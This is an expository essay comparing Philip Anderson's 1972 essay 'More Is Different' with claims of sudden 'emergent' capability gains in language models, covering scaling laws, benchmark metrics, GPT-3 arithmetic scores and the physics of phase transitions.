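# Anderson's "More Is Different" and sudden capability gains in language models: are benchmark thresholds new laws?

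## How language models are scaled and scored

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Over the past several years researchers have built larger and larger models, and on some tests the large ones succeed where smaller ones of the same design fail almost completely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For the general idea of emergence, it cites "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that new laws appear at each level of organisation in nature.

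The usual example is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a family of eight models that OpenAI trained on equal amounts of text, without programming a rule for addition into any of them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) notes that the models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) get under 1% of three-digit sums right, while the largest, with 175 billion, gets 80%.

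Citing Anderson's "More Is Different" to describe sudden capability gains raises the questions of what the comparison means and whether a threshold in a test score is anything like the laws he had in mind. Both questions depend on details of measurement, since a jump is a feature of a plot and someone chose what to put on each axis.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Brown and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 words. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed before training, which makes arithmetic awkward because, as the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) points out, large numbers split into tokens unpredictably. One four-digit number may be a single token while the next is two.

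Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The parameters that determine those probabilities start as random numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they find out what a model can do only after training it, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

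Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for a transformer's number of parameters: about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the layers' width. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion.

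Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. It follows from the other two quantities. To make one prediction the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for each training token, or

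C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 300 billion training tokens, the product is about 3 × 10²³.

"Scale" can mean any of these three. They usually grow together, so it makes little difference which one a researcher plots. Wei and colleagues mention an exception, Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but used a similar amount of training compute. By the formula above, Chinchilla's developers must have used about four times as much text. Chinchilla is therefore much smaller than Gopher on a plot against parameters, but about the same size on a plot against compute.

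Training a language model reduces its cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.3. The usual overall measure of how well a model predicts is its average loss over a long stretch of text it did not train on. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss.

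### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and looked at how the loss changed. It fell along a power law. For model size, with plenty of data and training time available, their formula is

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

with α about 0.076 and N₀ about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formulas for data and for compute have the same shape, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.050.

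These exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Halving it by increasing model size alone would take around 9,000 times as many parameters, and halving it through compute would take about a million times as much, even when used as efficiently as possible. But the improvement is steady. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured span more than seven orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more with only a slight departure from the curve.

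Taking logarithms of both sides shows why researchers draw these results the way they do:

log L = α log N₀ − α log N

With both axes logarithmic, the power law is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers can fit this line to the losses of a few small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

The original formula cannot hold forever, since it lets the loss fall towards zero and no model could predict human writing perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten at some point. Later researchers mostly add a constant, L(X) = ε + (X₀ / X)^α, where X stands for parameters, data or compute; *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) sets the two versions side by side. A much-used variant from 2022 handles parameters and data together:

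L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the other two terms as the loss added by having only N parameters and the loss added by a limited training run on a limited sample of text. Because the formula includes the constant E, only the loss in excess of E plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

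Here, "law" means a curve fitted to data rather than a result derived from a theory of how networks learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental settings give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues note that the value of N₀ depends on the vocabulary and tokenization, so it has no fundamental meaning.

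More importantly for the addition example, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny part of that text. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model went from one-in-ten guesses on those tokens to perfect certainty, its average loss would drop by 0.000023. Doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 2.5 lowers that loss by about 0.13, which is several thousand times more. So a model could suddenly learn arithmetic with no visible change in the loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day.

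Ganguli and colleagues find that lower loss goes loosely with better performance on many tasks, and some scores rise fairly evenly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the GPT-3 models improve at every step in size, from 7% for the smallest to 71% for the largest. The same eight models, with the same smooth loss curve, improve abruptly at three-digit addition. We therefore can't predict from the loss curve alone which tasks will improve evenly and which abruptly.

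### From outputs to a score

A model that only continues text can take a test if someone writes the test as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a translation example in which the prompt (the text given to the model) stops just before the Swahili translation of a phrase. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains solved examples before the real question. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100. One-shot prompting uses one example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so any learning from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

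A model's score depends a good deal on the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model scores 80% on three-digit addition when the prompt includes several solved examples, but 66% when it includes only one.

Testers commonly let a model generate an answer, or they list several options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each. A metric is the rule that turns this output into a number. Four metrics recur in the dispute over emergent abilities. The definitions here follow *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that the choice of metric produces many of the jumps in capability.

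- Exact match gives 1 if the generated text is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.
- Token edit distance is the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities that the model assigned and what turned out to be correct, so that lower is better.

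The sum of 556 and 497 is 1053. A model that answers 1063 scores 0 under exact match, the rule Brown and colleagues used for arithmetic, just as it would for gibberish. If each digit is a token, its edit distance from the correct answer is 1, which is close to perfect.

The two metrics for multiple-choice questions, the grade and the Brier score, differ in a similar way. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.31, 0.20 and 0.19, its grade is 0. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the grade rises to 1, though the model's output has hardly changed. The Brier score, summed over the four options, only falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

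The finer metrics also have problems. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score because it depends on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers. With four options, a model that splits its probability evenly between two wrong ones scores 1.5, and one that spreads it equally over all four scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears considerably improved even though it is only guessing. On this view, a falling Brier score counts as real improvement on such a question only once it drops below 0.75. The objection seems fair, since a smoothly improving score may track something other than the ability to pick the right answer.

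Testers average any metric over many questions, and two reference points help interpret the average. One is the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options and close to zero when the model has to produce a number itself. The other is the smallest difference the test can register. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each type of arithmetic, so their accuracy figures move in steps of 0.05 percentage points. A model that gets one problem in 10,000 right would most likely score zero on such a test.

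### Reading a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots score against a measure of scale, with scale on the horizontal axis. That axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and the step from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. This spreads out the smaller models. On a linear axis running up to 175 billion, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would crowd into the leftmost 8% of the plot.

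But the logarithmic axis can also make a steady rise look sudden. If a score rose in strict proportion to the number of parameters and reached 80% at 175 billion, it would be 6% at 13 billion, 3% at 6.7 billion and about 1% at 2.7 billion. On a logarithmic axis, these scores form a long flat stretch with a steep climb at the end, the shape that Ganguli and colleagues liken to a hockey stick.

The metric threshold is the scale at which the score first rises above chance. A capability jump is a steep rise in score between one model and a larger one, and it can occur at a different scale from the threshold. For three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3, Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion parameters, or 2.3 × 10²² operations, but most of the rise comes between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

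That last interval is also by far the widest in the family. Each of the earlier GPT-3 models is between about 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before it, but the final model is more than 13 times the size of its predecessor. The interval takes up over a third of the plot's width and contains no data, only a line drawn to connect its two ends. The score might have climbed evenly across the gap or risen sharply somewhere in the middle, and there is no way to tell which from the eight models.

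Each point on the curve is a separate model, which its developers trained from scratch with its own random starting numbers. The curve compares finished models, much as a chart of adult body weight against brain size compares different species. It does not show one system growing and acquiring a skill at a certain moment, since the 13-billion-parameter model never turned into the 175-billion-parameter one.

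## 1972: what Anderson meant by new laws at each level

Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is a four-page essay in *Science* about whether sciences other than particle physics can discover anything fundamental. He expanded it from a 1967 lecture at the University of California. Anderson worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories on many-body physics, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together.

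### Reduction without construction

Anderson begins by accepting reductionism, the view that one set of fundamental laws governs all matter, including our minds and bodies. He also accepts that physicists know those laws pretty well except under extreme conditions. But he objects to the conclusion many people drew from this, that only scientists working on those laws are doing fundamental research.

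Anderson found that conclusion in a passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who divided research into "intensive" and "extensive". Intensive research looks for fundamental laws, and extensive research explains phenomena with known laws. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics (the physics of solids and liquids). The speaker urged the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems, and seemed to think that only device engineering remained.

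Anderson argues that reductionism does not imply the constructionist hypothesis. Reductionism is the claim that everything obeys the fundamental laws. The constructionist hypothesis is the claim that someone who knows those laws could work out everything else from them. Anderson accepts reductionism but rejects the constructionist hypothesis, because he thinks scale and complexity prevent us from understanding a large collection of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles".

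Anderson then arranges the sciences in a rough order, so that the things each science studies obey the laws of the science before it. The order runs from particle physics through many-body physics, chemistry and molecular biology up to psychology and the social sciences. At each stage, he writes, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary", and finding them takes as much creativity as at the stage before.

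Anderson's new laws are regularities in the behaviour of large systems, and scientists need new concepts to state them. He warns that he does not mean different fundamental laws take over at different scales, as when physicists need general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for atoms. Practically everything the essay discusses obeys ordinary electrodynamics and quantum theory.

Some physicists would not call these laws. In *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) wrote that the study of complex systems had produced no new laws of physics, only lessons about how to approach such systems. The disagreement is probably about words, because Kadanoff later named a paper in honour of Anderson's essay. "Level-specific law" is a less ambiguous term for what Anderson had in mind. It means a regularity that is stated in variables of the whole system and holds across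 many differences in the parts.

### From ammonia to sugar

Anderson's main example is a series of molecules, starting with ammonia. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is slightly negative and the hydrogen end slightly positive, which gives the molecule an electric dipole moment. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his professor taught him that nothing has a dipole moment.

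The professor had said that no stationary state, meaning one that doesn't change over time, has a dipole moment. The ammonia pyramid isn't stationary, because the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. It does this by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. The stationary state is an equal superposition, or quantum mixture, of the pyramid and its mirror image, in which the two dipole moments cancel. In general, a stationary state has the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. The laws that matter for ammonia treat left and right alike, so its stationary state must too.

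Anderson then moves to heavier molecules. He says that hydrogen phosphide (phosphine), which has the same shape as ammonia and twice the mass, inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, though theory implied that it must invert. His last example is sugar, with about 40 atoms. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes spirals in the same direction, and it never inverts. At this point, Anderson says, we have to forget about inversion and ignore the left-right symmetry. The symmetry laws still hold, but the individual molecule breaks the symmetry. If chemists make sugar from scratch, they get left-handed and right-handed molecules in equal numbers, so the symmetry still holds on average.

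Phosphine inverts far more slowly than Anderson said. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that experimenters had tried and failed for more than 80 years to detect the effect of its inversion. Tunnelling splits a molecule's lowest energy level in two, and the size of the gap gives the rate of inversion. They calculate a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹ or less for phosphine, compared with 0.8 cm⁻¹ for ammonia. Multiplying by the speed of light gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ inversions a second for ammonia, close to Anderson's number, and at most about three a second for phosphine. Phosphine is therefore at least eight billion times slower than ammonia, not ten times slower as Anderson had said. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, cites a higher estimate of phosphine's rate, but it is still 80 million times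 slower than ammonia's.

The correction does no harm to Anderson's argument. The rate is so much lower because tunnelling falls off roughly exponentially as the barrier grows, and McKenzie gives barriers of about 0.22 electronvolts for ammonia and 1.5 for phosphine. A standard approximation is

rate ∝ exp(−k w √(mV))

where V is the height of the barrier, w its width, m the mass that has to move, and k a constant that depends on the barrier's shape. The rate drops very fast, but the formula contains no jump, and no finite barrier brings the rate to exactly zero. On an ordinary axis the step from ammonia to phosphine would look like a fall from a large number to nothing. On a logarithmic axis it would be two points on a steep slope.

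The change is also smooth within phosphine itself. Sousa-Silva and colleagues calculated that the gap grows as the molecule's bending vibration gains energy, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ cm⁻¹ at the first step of excitation to 10⁻⁵ at the third and 10⁻⁴ at the fourth, where they expect modern instruments to be able to detect it. Whether a molecule is "not observed to invert" therefore depends partly on the instruments.

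So there is no particular inversion rate at which a molecule acquires a fixed shape. Chemists can treat the shape as fixed once inversion takes much longer than anything they want to study. McKenzie explains that contact with the environment destroys the superposition of the two shapes, so even ammonia has a definite shape in a warm or dense gas. If a molecule tunnels very slowly, a weak disturbance is enough to fix its shape. In Anderson's opening example, therefore, the right description of a molecule changes without a jump in the inversion rate.

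Anderson also challenges constructionists to start from quantum mechanics and predict ammonia's inversion without ever using the pyramid, which is not itself a stationary state. Chemists usually simplify such calculations by holding the atomic nuclei in place while they work out what the electrons do. McKenzie reports that Lang and colleagues recently managed without this simplification for a molecule of three deuterium nuclei and two electrons, and obtained the triangle seen in experiments. A sugar molecule has many more nuclei, but the result shows that scientists can calculate more from the fundamental laws as methods and computers improve.

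### Broken symmetry

Anderson argues that broken symmetry is normal in much larger systems. The laws of physics allow several equivalent states, and the system stays in one of them. For example, the laws treat every point in space alike, yet the atoms of a crystal sit at particular points. The whole crystal could have formed slightly to one side with the same energy. Similarly, some crystals have a dipole moment that could have pointed the other way. These crystals are so large that no thermal or quantum disturbance would reverse the dipole moment even in the age of the universe.

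A broken symmetry has consequences that physicists can measure. The atoms of a crystal keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one side moves the whole crystal. Anderson calls this rigidity, and he thinks the word also suits superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. Their broken symmetry is very hard to picture. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they worked out the explanation from those laws. This delay is perhaps his best evidence against the constructionist hypothesis.

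He makes a related point about atomic nuclei. Physicists long thought of the nucleus as a featureless ball, until they realised that it could be shaped like a football or a plate. Anderson says that three or four or ten particles whirling around each other do not define a shape. Shape is exactly defined only for an infinite number of particles. Physicists work out how a large body of that shape would rotate and vibrate, then recognise an imperfect version of the same pattern in a real nucleus.

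### Why only infinite systems have sharp transitions

This reasoning about infinitely many parts also underlies the theory of phase transitions, such as freezing or the sudden magnetisation of iron as it cools. Anderson writes that these transitions become mathematically sharp in the limit of large systems. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, shows why they can't be sharp in any finite system.

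Suppose a system can be in many arrangements c, each with an energy H(c). At temperature T (measured in units of energy), the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(−H(c)/T). Adding up these terms gives a quantity Z, and from Z comes the free energy F:

Z = Σ exp(−H(c)/T)

F = −T log Z

Physicists calculate quantities such as magnetisation from how the free energy, F, changes with temperature or magnetic field. A sharp phase transition is a point where F stops being smooth. In a model with a finite number of parts, each with a few possible states, the partition function, Z, is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so its logarithm, and therefore F, is smooth too. Only an infinite sum can produce a kink. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree on whether the formula for Z could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a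 vote.

The Ising model of a magnet shows what happens as the number of parts grows toward infinity. Each atom is a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to line up. For a single spin in a magnetic field h, measured relative to the temperature, the average value is tanh h, a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. In the extreme case where N spins are coupled so strongly that they always point the same way, the average becomes tanh(Nh). In a weak field of h = 0.01, the average is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for a hundred and almost exactly 1 for ten thousand. The curve's slope at zero field is N, so the curve gets steeper with each added spin but is vertical only when N is infinite.

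The steep part of this curve appears as the field changes, and the number of spins only determines how steep it is. If we fix the field at 0.01 and add spins one at a time, the magnetisation climbs smoothly. But Wei and colleagues plot their results against model size. A capability jump and a phase transition are therefore steep along different axes, which complicates comparing them.

### Butterfield on what happens before the limit

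Kadanoff concludes that, strictly speaking, no phase transition occurs in real objects, because they have a finite number of atoms. He regards phase transitions as partly products of the human imagination, which we reach by extrapolating from large bodies to infinite ones. But water does boil, and it would be odd if Anderson's best examples of new behaviour existed only in mathematics.

In *Less is Different*, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible, though people often assume otherwise. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, or of smaller systems, and reduction as deduction from the theory of the parts, using suitable definitions. He finds both in phase transitions, where physicists can deduce the sharp transition from the theory of the parts by letting the number of parts, N, go to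 infinity.

He then argues that a weaker kind of novelty appears before the limit, at finite N, and that this is the kind that physically exists. In the magnet, it is the very steep rise. He adopts a rule from the philosopher of physics Paul Mainwood for when a finite system has a phase transition. The system has one if its free energy would have a kink or other singularity in the infinite limit and, if we want to exclude tiny systems, N is also large enough. "Large enough" is vague, but Butterfield points out that "boil" is too.

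Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, describe a finite system that gains the new behaviour and then loses it. As the system approaches certain transitions, the distance over which its parts influence one another grows. While that distance is small compared with the sample, measurements look as they would for an infinite system, with apparent sharp corners and infinite peaks. Extremely close to the transition, the distance becomes comparable to the size of the sample, and the peaks turn out to be tall, narrow and finite.

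Deducing such behaviour after the fact is compatible with Anderson's essay, because he accepted reductionism from the start. He denied that people could have worked it out from the fundamental laws alone, and the history mostly supports him. Anyone who tried, he wrote, would face "two impossible things": working out how an infinite number of bodies behave, and then transferring the answer to a system of limited size. Physicists now carry out versions of both steps, but in simplified models such as Ising's, and usually for behaviour that experimenters have already seen. McKenzie notes that theorists failed to predict most new states of matter, including superconductivity and superfluidity, even though they knew the laws that the particles obey. In the few successful predictions he lists, the theorists started from a simplified model, never from the electrons and nuclei of a specific material.

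### Four tests for a new law

Anderson never defines "new law" or lists criteria for one, but his examples share features that suggest four tests for judging other cases. The tests are an interpretation of the essay, and their wording is not Anderson's.

- Is there a new variable of the whole? A sugar molecule is left-handed or right-handed, and none of its atoms is.
- Is there a regularity stated in that variable? Once physicists treat a nucleus as football-shaped, they can account for the pattern of energies at which it rotates.
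- Does the regularity survive changes in the parts? Anderson says that magnets, liquid crystals and many other kinds of matter follow the same general scheme of broken symmetry.
- Was it out of practical reach from small cases? Here his examples are the shape of the nucleus and the 30-year wait for a theory of superconductivity.

The variable in the first test must be coarse-grained, meaning that it summarises many microscopic details and still supports prediction, as temperature does. A total or an average isn't enough by itself. Mass is a property of a whole crystal, but it is just the sum of the atoms' masses (apart from a tiny correction), and McKenzie gives it as an example of a property that is not emergent.

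Superconductivity passes all four tests. Physicists describe the collective state of the electrons with a single quantity, the order parameter, and the laws of superconductivity are about that quantity. These laws hold for metals with very different crystal structures and chemical compositions. According to McKenzie, adding non-magnetic impurities to the simplest superconductors does not affect their superconductivity.

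The test of practical reach is the least reliable of the four, because its result depends on who is calculating and when. A regularity that passed it in 1972 could fail it in 2026 without changing. The other three tests concern the system, so they should count for more.

The list does not include abruptness. Anderson comes closest to it in a sentence about freezing: "the crystal suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry". He partly withdraws "unpredictably" a few lines later, when he says that people could work out the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century without complicated reasoning. "Suddenly" describes freezing fairly well, but a liquid freezes because its temperature changes, while the number of atoms stays the same.

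Other cases in physics show that an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of novelty that interested Anderson. When water boils, its density drops abruptly, yet McKenzie argues that a liquid and a gas differ only in degree, because the right sequence of pressures and temperatures can turn one into the other without any jump. In glasses and some magnetic materials, by contrast, new behaviour sets in gradually as the material cools.

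### The end of the essay, and 1991

Towards the end, Anderson considers how far up the sciences his ideas might reach. He suggests that DNA is something like a crystal that carries information, and notes that living things also show regular rhythms in time. He admits that he is piling "speculation on speculation", and that "there may well be no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in many-body physics and how it appears in truly complex biological and cultural systems. He is willing to carry over only the idea that taking a system apart may teach us a great deal, while building it up from its parts is all but impossible.

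Anderson is much less cautious in the last lines, where he cites Marx for the idea that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. He then retells an exchange from Paris in the 1920s, in which Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." Read loosely, this ending suggests that any large enough increase in quantity produces something new in kind. Almost any threshold would then count, including those on the benchmark plots for which machine-learning researchers later borrowed the slogan. Hemingway's reply could also mean that the rich differ only in having more money.

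The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay. McKenzie, drawing on a biography by Andrew Zangwill, says that Anderson met the term through biologists who admired "More Is Different" and first used it in print in 1981. He used it in his own account of the essay in a 1991 *Physics Today* column, *Is Complexity Physics?*, which called "More Is Different" one of the early manifestos of a quiet revolution in physics and described a crystal's or superconductor's new symmetry as an "emergent property". He was also still arguing with particle physicists, two of whom had written in *The New York Times* that the rest of physics only applies fundamental laws known since the 1920s. Anderson asked what broken symmetry was, if not fundamental.

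By 1991 physics departments had to assess unfamiliar fields when hiring, including neural networks and learning systems, and Anderson favoured a general science of complexity that would include such subjects. He worried, however, that it might turn out like General Systems Theory, an earlier attempt at a single framework for many sciences, which he considered premature and intellectually lightweight. He wanted specific mechanisms and ideas that researchers could test. Occasionally one of these would apply in two subjects, he wrote, but "we do not attempt to force the integration".

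## 2020 to 2022: how the slogan came to describe benchmark jumps

Computer scientists predicted abrupt changes in large AI systems long before large language models existed. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg argued that such a system would suddenly change from disjointed parts into a coherent whole once those parts were densely enough connected. They were thinking of the programs of their day, such as networks of concepts in which activity spreads from each concept to its neighbours.

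A random network shows the kind of transition they meant. Suppose someone adds links at random between the nodes of a very large network until each node has c links on average. The largest connected cluster then contains a share S of the nodes, where

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

When c is at most 1, the only solution is S = 0, and the network consists of small separate pieces. At c = 1.1 the largest cluster contains 18% of the nodes, and at c = 2 it contains 80%.

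Wei and colleagues cite Huberman and Hogg when they describe a capability jump as a phase transition. But the random network, like the Ising magnet, changes abruptly while its number of parts stays the same.

### GPT-3 and addition

Anderson's slogan had reached the scaling literature by January 2020. At the end of their paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smoothly falling loss could hide large changes in what models can do, and added "more is different" in quotation marks without citing the essay. They gave the example of an economy, whose steady growth does not show which new technologies lie behind it. In the same discussion they likened the scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are like. The gas law is a good example of what Anderson meant by a higher-level law, but Kaplan and colleagues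 used it to describe the smooth curves, not the changes they might hide.

GPT-3 gave an example of such a hidden change four months later. The table shows how well its eight models did addition when the prompt contained 50 solved examples. The scores come from Brown and colleagues and the compute figures from Wei and colleagues.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Three-digit sums right, out of 2,000 | Three-digit accuracy | Two-digit accuracy |
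|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 | 0.15% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 9 | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 6 | 0.30% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 11 | 0.55% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 15 | 0.75% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 | 0.90% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 168 | 8.4% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1,608 | 80.4% | 100% |

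*Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes the curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, which is slightly too simple. The six smallest models rise from 3 correct three-digit sums to 18 as their size grows more than fiftyfold. The next doubling in size multiplies the score by nine, to 168, which is clearly too many to come from guessing. The last step multiplies the score by nearly ten, but it takes 13 times as many parameters. Relative to size, the score therefore grows fastest at the metric threshold.

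The model size at which accuracy jumps depends on the length of the numbers. The 13-billion-parameter model gets more than half of the two-digit sums right, but even the largest model gets only about a quarter of the four-digit sums and a tenth of the five-digit sums right.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the largest model had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. The model also often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. Both findings suggest that it had learned some unreliable procedure for adding.

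The same paper reports generally smooth improvement on word-scrambling tasks, but notes a steeper rise on one that requires the model to remove random punctuation and spaces inserted between the letters of a word. The eight models score about 0.1%, 0.3%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 27% and 67% on it. The two-digit addition scores aren't so different, and whether a series like this counts as a jump is partly a matter of judgement. Every model failed at spelling a word backwards.

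*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on correct answers to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as models grew, a smoother trend than accuracy showed. It also describes "phases of learning" in the GPT-3 family, based on two questions about who the first and second US presidents were. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models recognised that the questions were about presidents but favoured George Washington for both. Only even larger models got both right. By the end of 2020, researchers had therefore seen both smooth improvement and seemingly distinct stages on the same kind of task.

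### Predictable loss and unpredictable tasks

In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues made this combination their main subject. Besides GPT-3's addition, they give two examples of what they call "abrupt specific capability scaling". One is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters score under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scores 60%. The other is writing short programs, tested on a family of Google models. The success rate rises from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters.

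They were mainly worried about what this meant for developers. A company can use a scaling law to justify the cost of a larger model because the law predicts how much the loss will fall, but it doesn't predict which abilities the model will gain or whether some of them will be harmful. Their impression was that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but aren't especially rare. They called for a systematic study of how common jumps are, which tasks have them and whether anything gives advance warning. They do not cite Anderson, and their argument doesn't depend on his, since it concerns only what developers can and cannot forecast.

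A much larger collection of tasks, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-Bench), came out the same year. According to Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Nautilus reports that scores rose smoothly with scale on most tasks, but on others stayed near zero and then jumped.

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and found a different balance. Of 210 tasks, 58 improved smoothly and 67 jumped. On another 45, no model of the time did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, often because the scores didn't follow scale or the test had too few questions. By this count, about a third of the tasks jumped, which fits the impression of Ganguli and colleagues, but fewer tasks improved smoothly than jumped.

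Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involved some judgement. They counted a task as a jump if scores stayed "near-random" up to some scale and then rose well above chance, and two of them had to agree on what counted as near-random. One of the 67 tasks has only 32 questions, so a single answer moves its score by about three percentage points. They also found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of jumps, which surprised them because addition was among the earliest examples.

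### From "more is different" to "emergent abilities"

Wei and colleagues, whose definition made "emergent abilities" a common phrase, say that they adapted it from Steinhardt (2022) and that it is rooted in "More Is Different". In that 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took one lesson from Anderson, that a change in quantity can lead to unexpected differences in quality. He looked for the same pattern outside physics as well. A little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough starts a nuclear reaction. A few cars move freely along a road, but too many cause a traffic jam. In small populations, nearly everyone had to hunt or farm, while in large ones many could specialise in other work.

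Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether sudden (as with uranium) or more gradual (as with specialisation). He kept "phase transition" for the sudden changes. He wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers that they could not forecast the field by extending current trends alone.

Uranium is a poor example of unpredictability, however. Suppose that each fission sets off k others on average. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to a total of

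1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions. This comes to 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The reaction becomes self-sustaining at k = 1. Physicists who build up the material piece by piece can plot the inverse of this total, which shrinks towards zero, and estimate the critical amount before they reach it. They can extrapolate from small quantities to the threshold because they know which quantity to plot.

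The traffic jam is closer to Anderson's examples. A jam has properties that no single car has, such as its length, and it usually moves backwards along the road while the cars in it move forwards. Traffic engineers can relate the flow of cars to their density without knowing the make of each car. A similar relation holds on many roads, whether or not jams start at a sharp threshold. Steinhardt's examples include both a sharp change that scientists can predict from smaller amounts and a regularity of the whole system that needs no sharp change.

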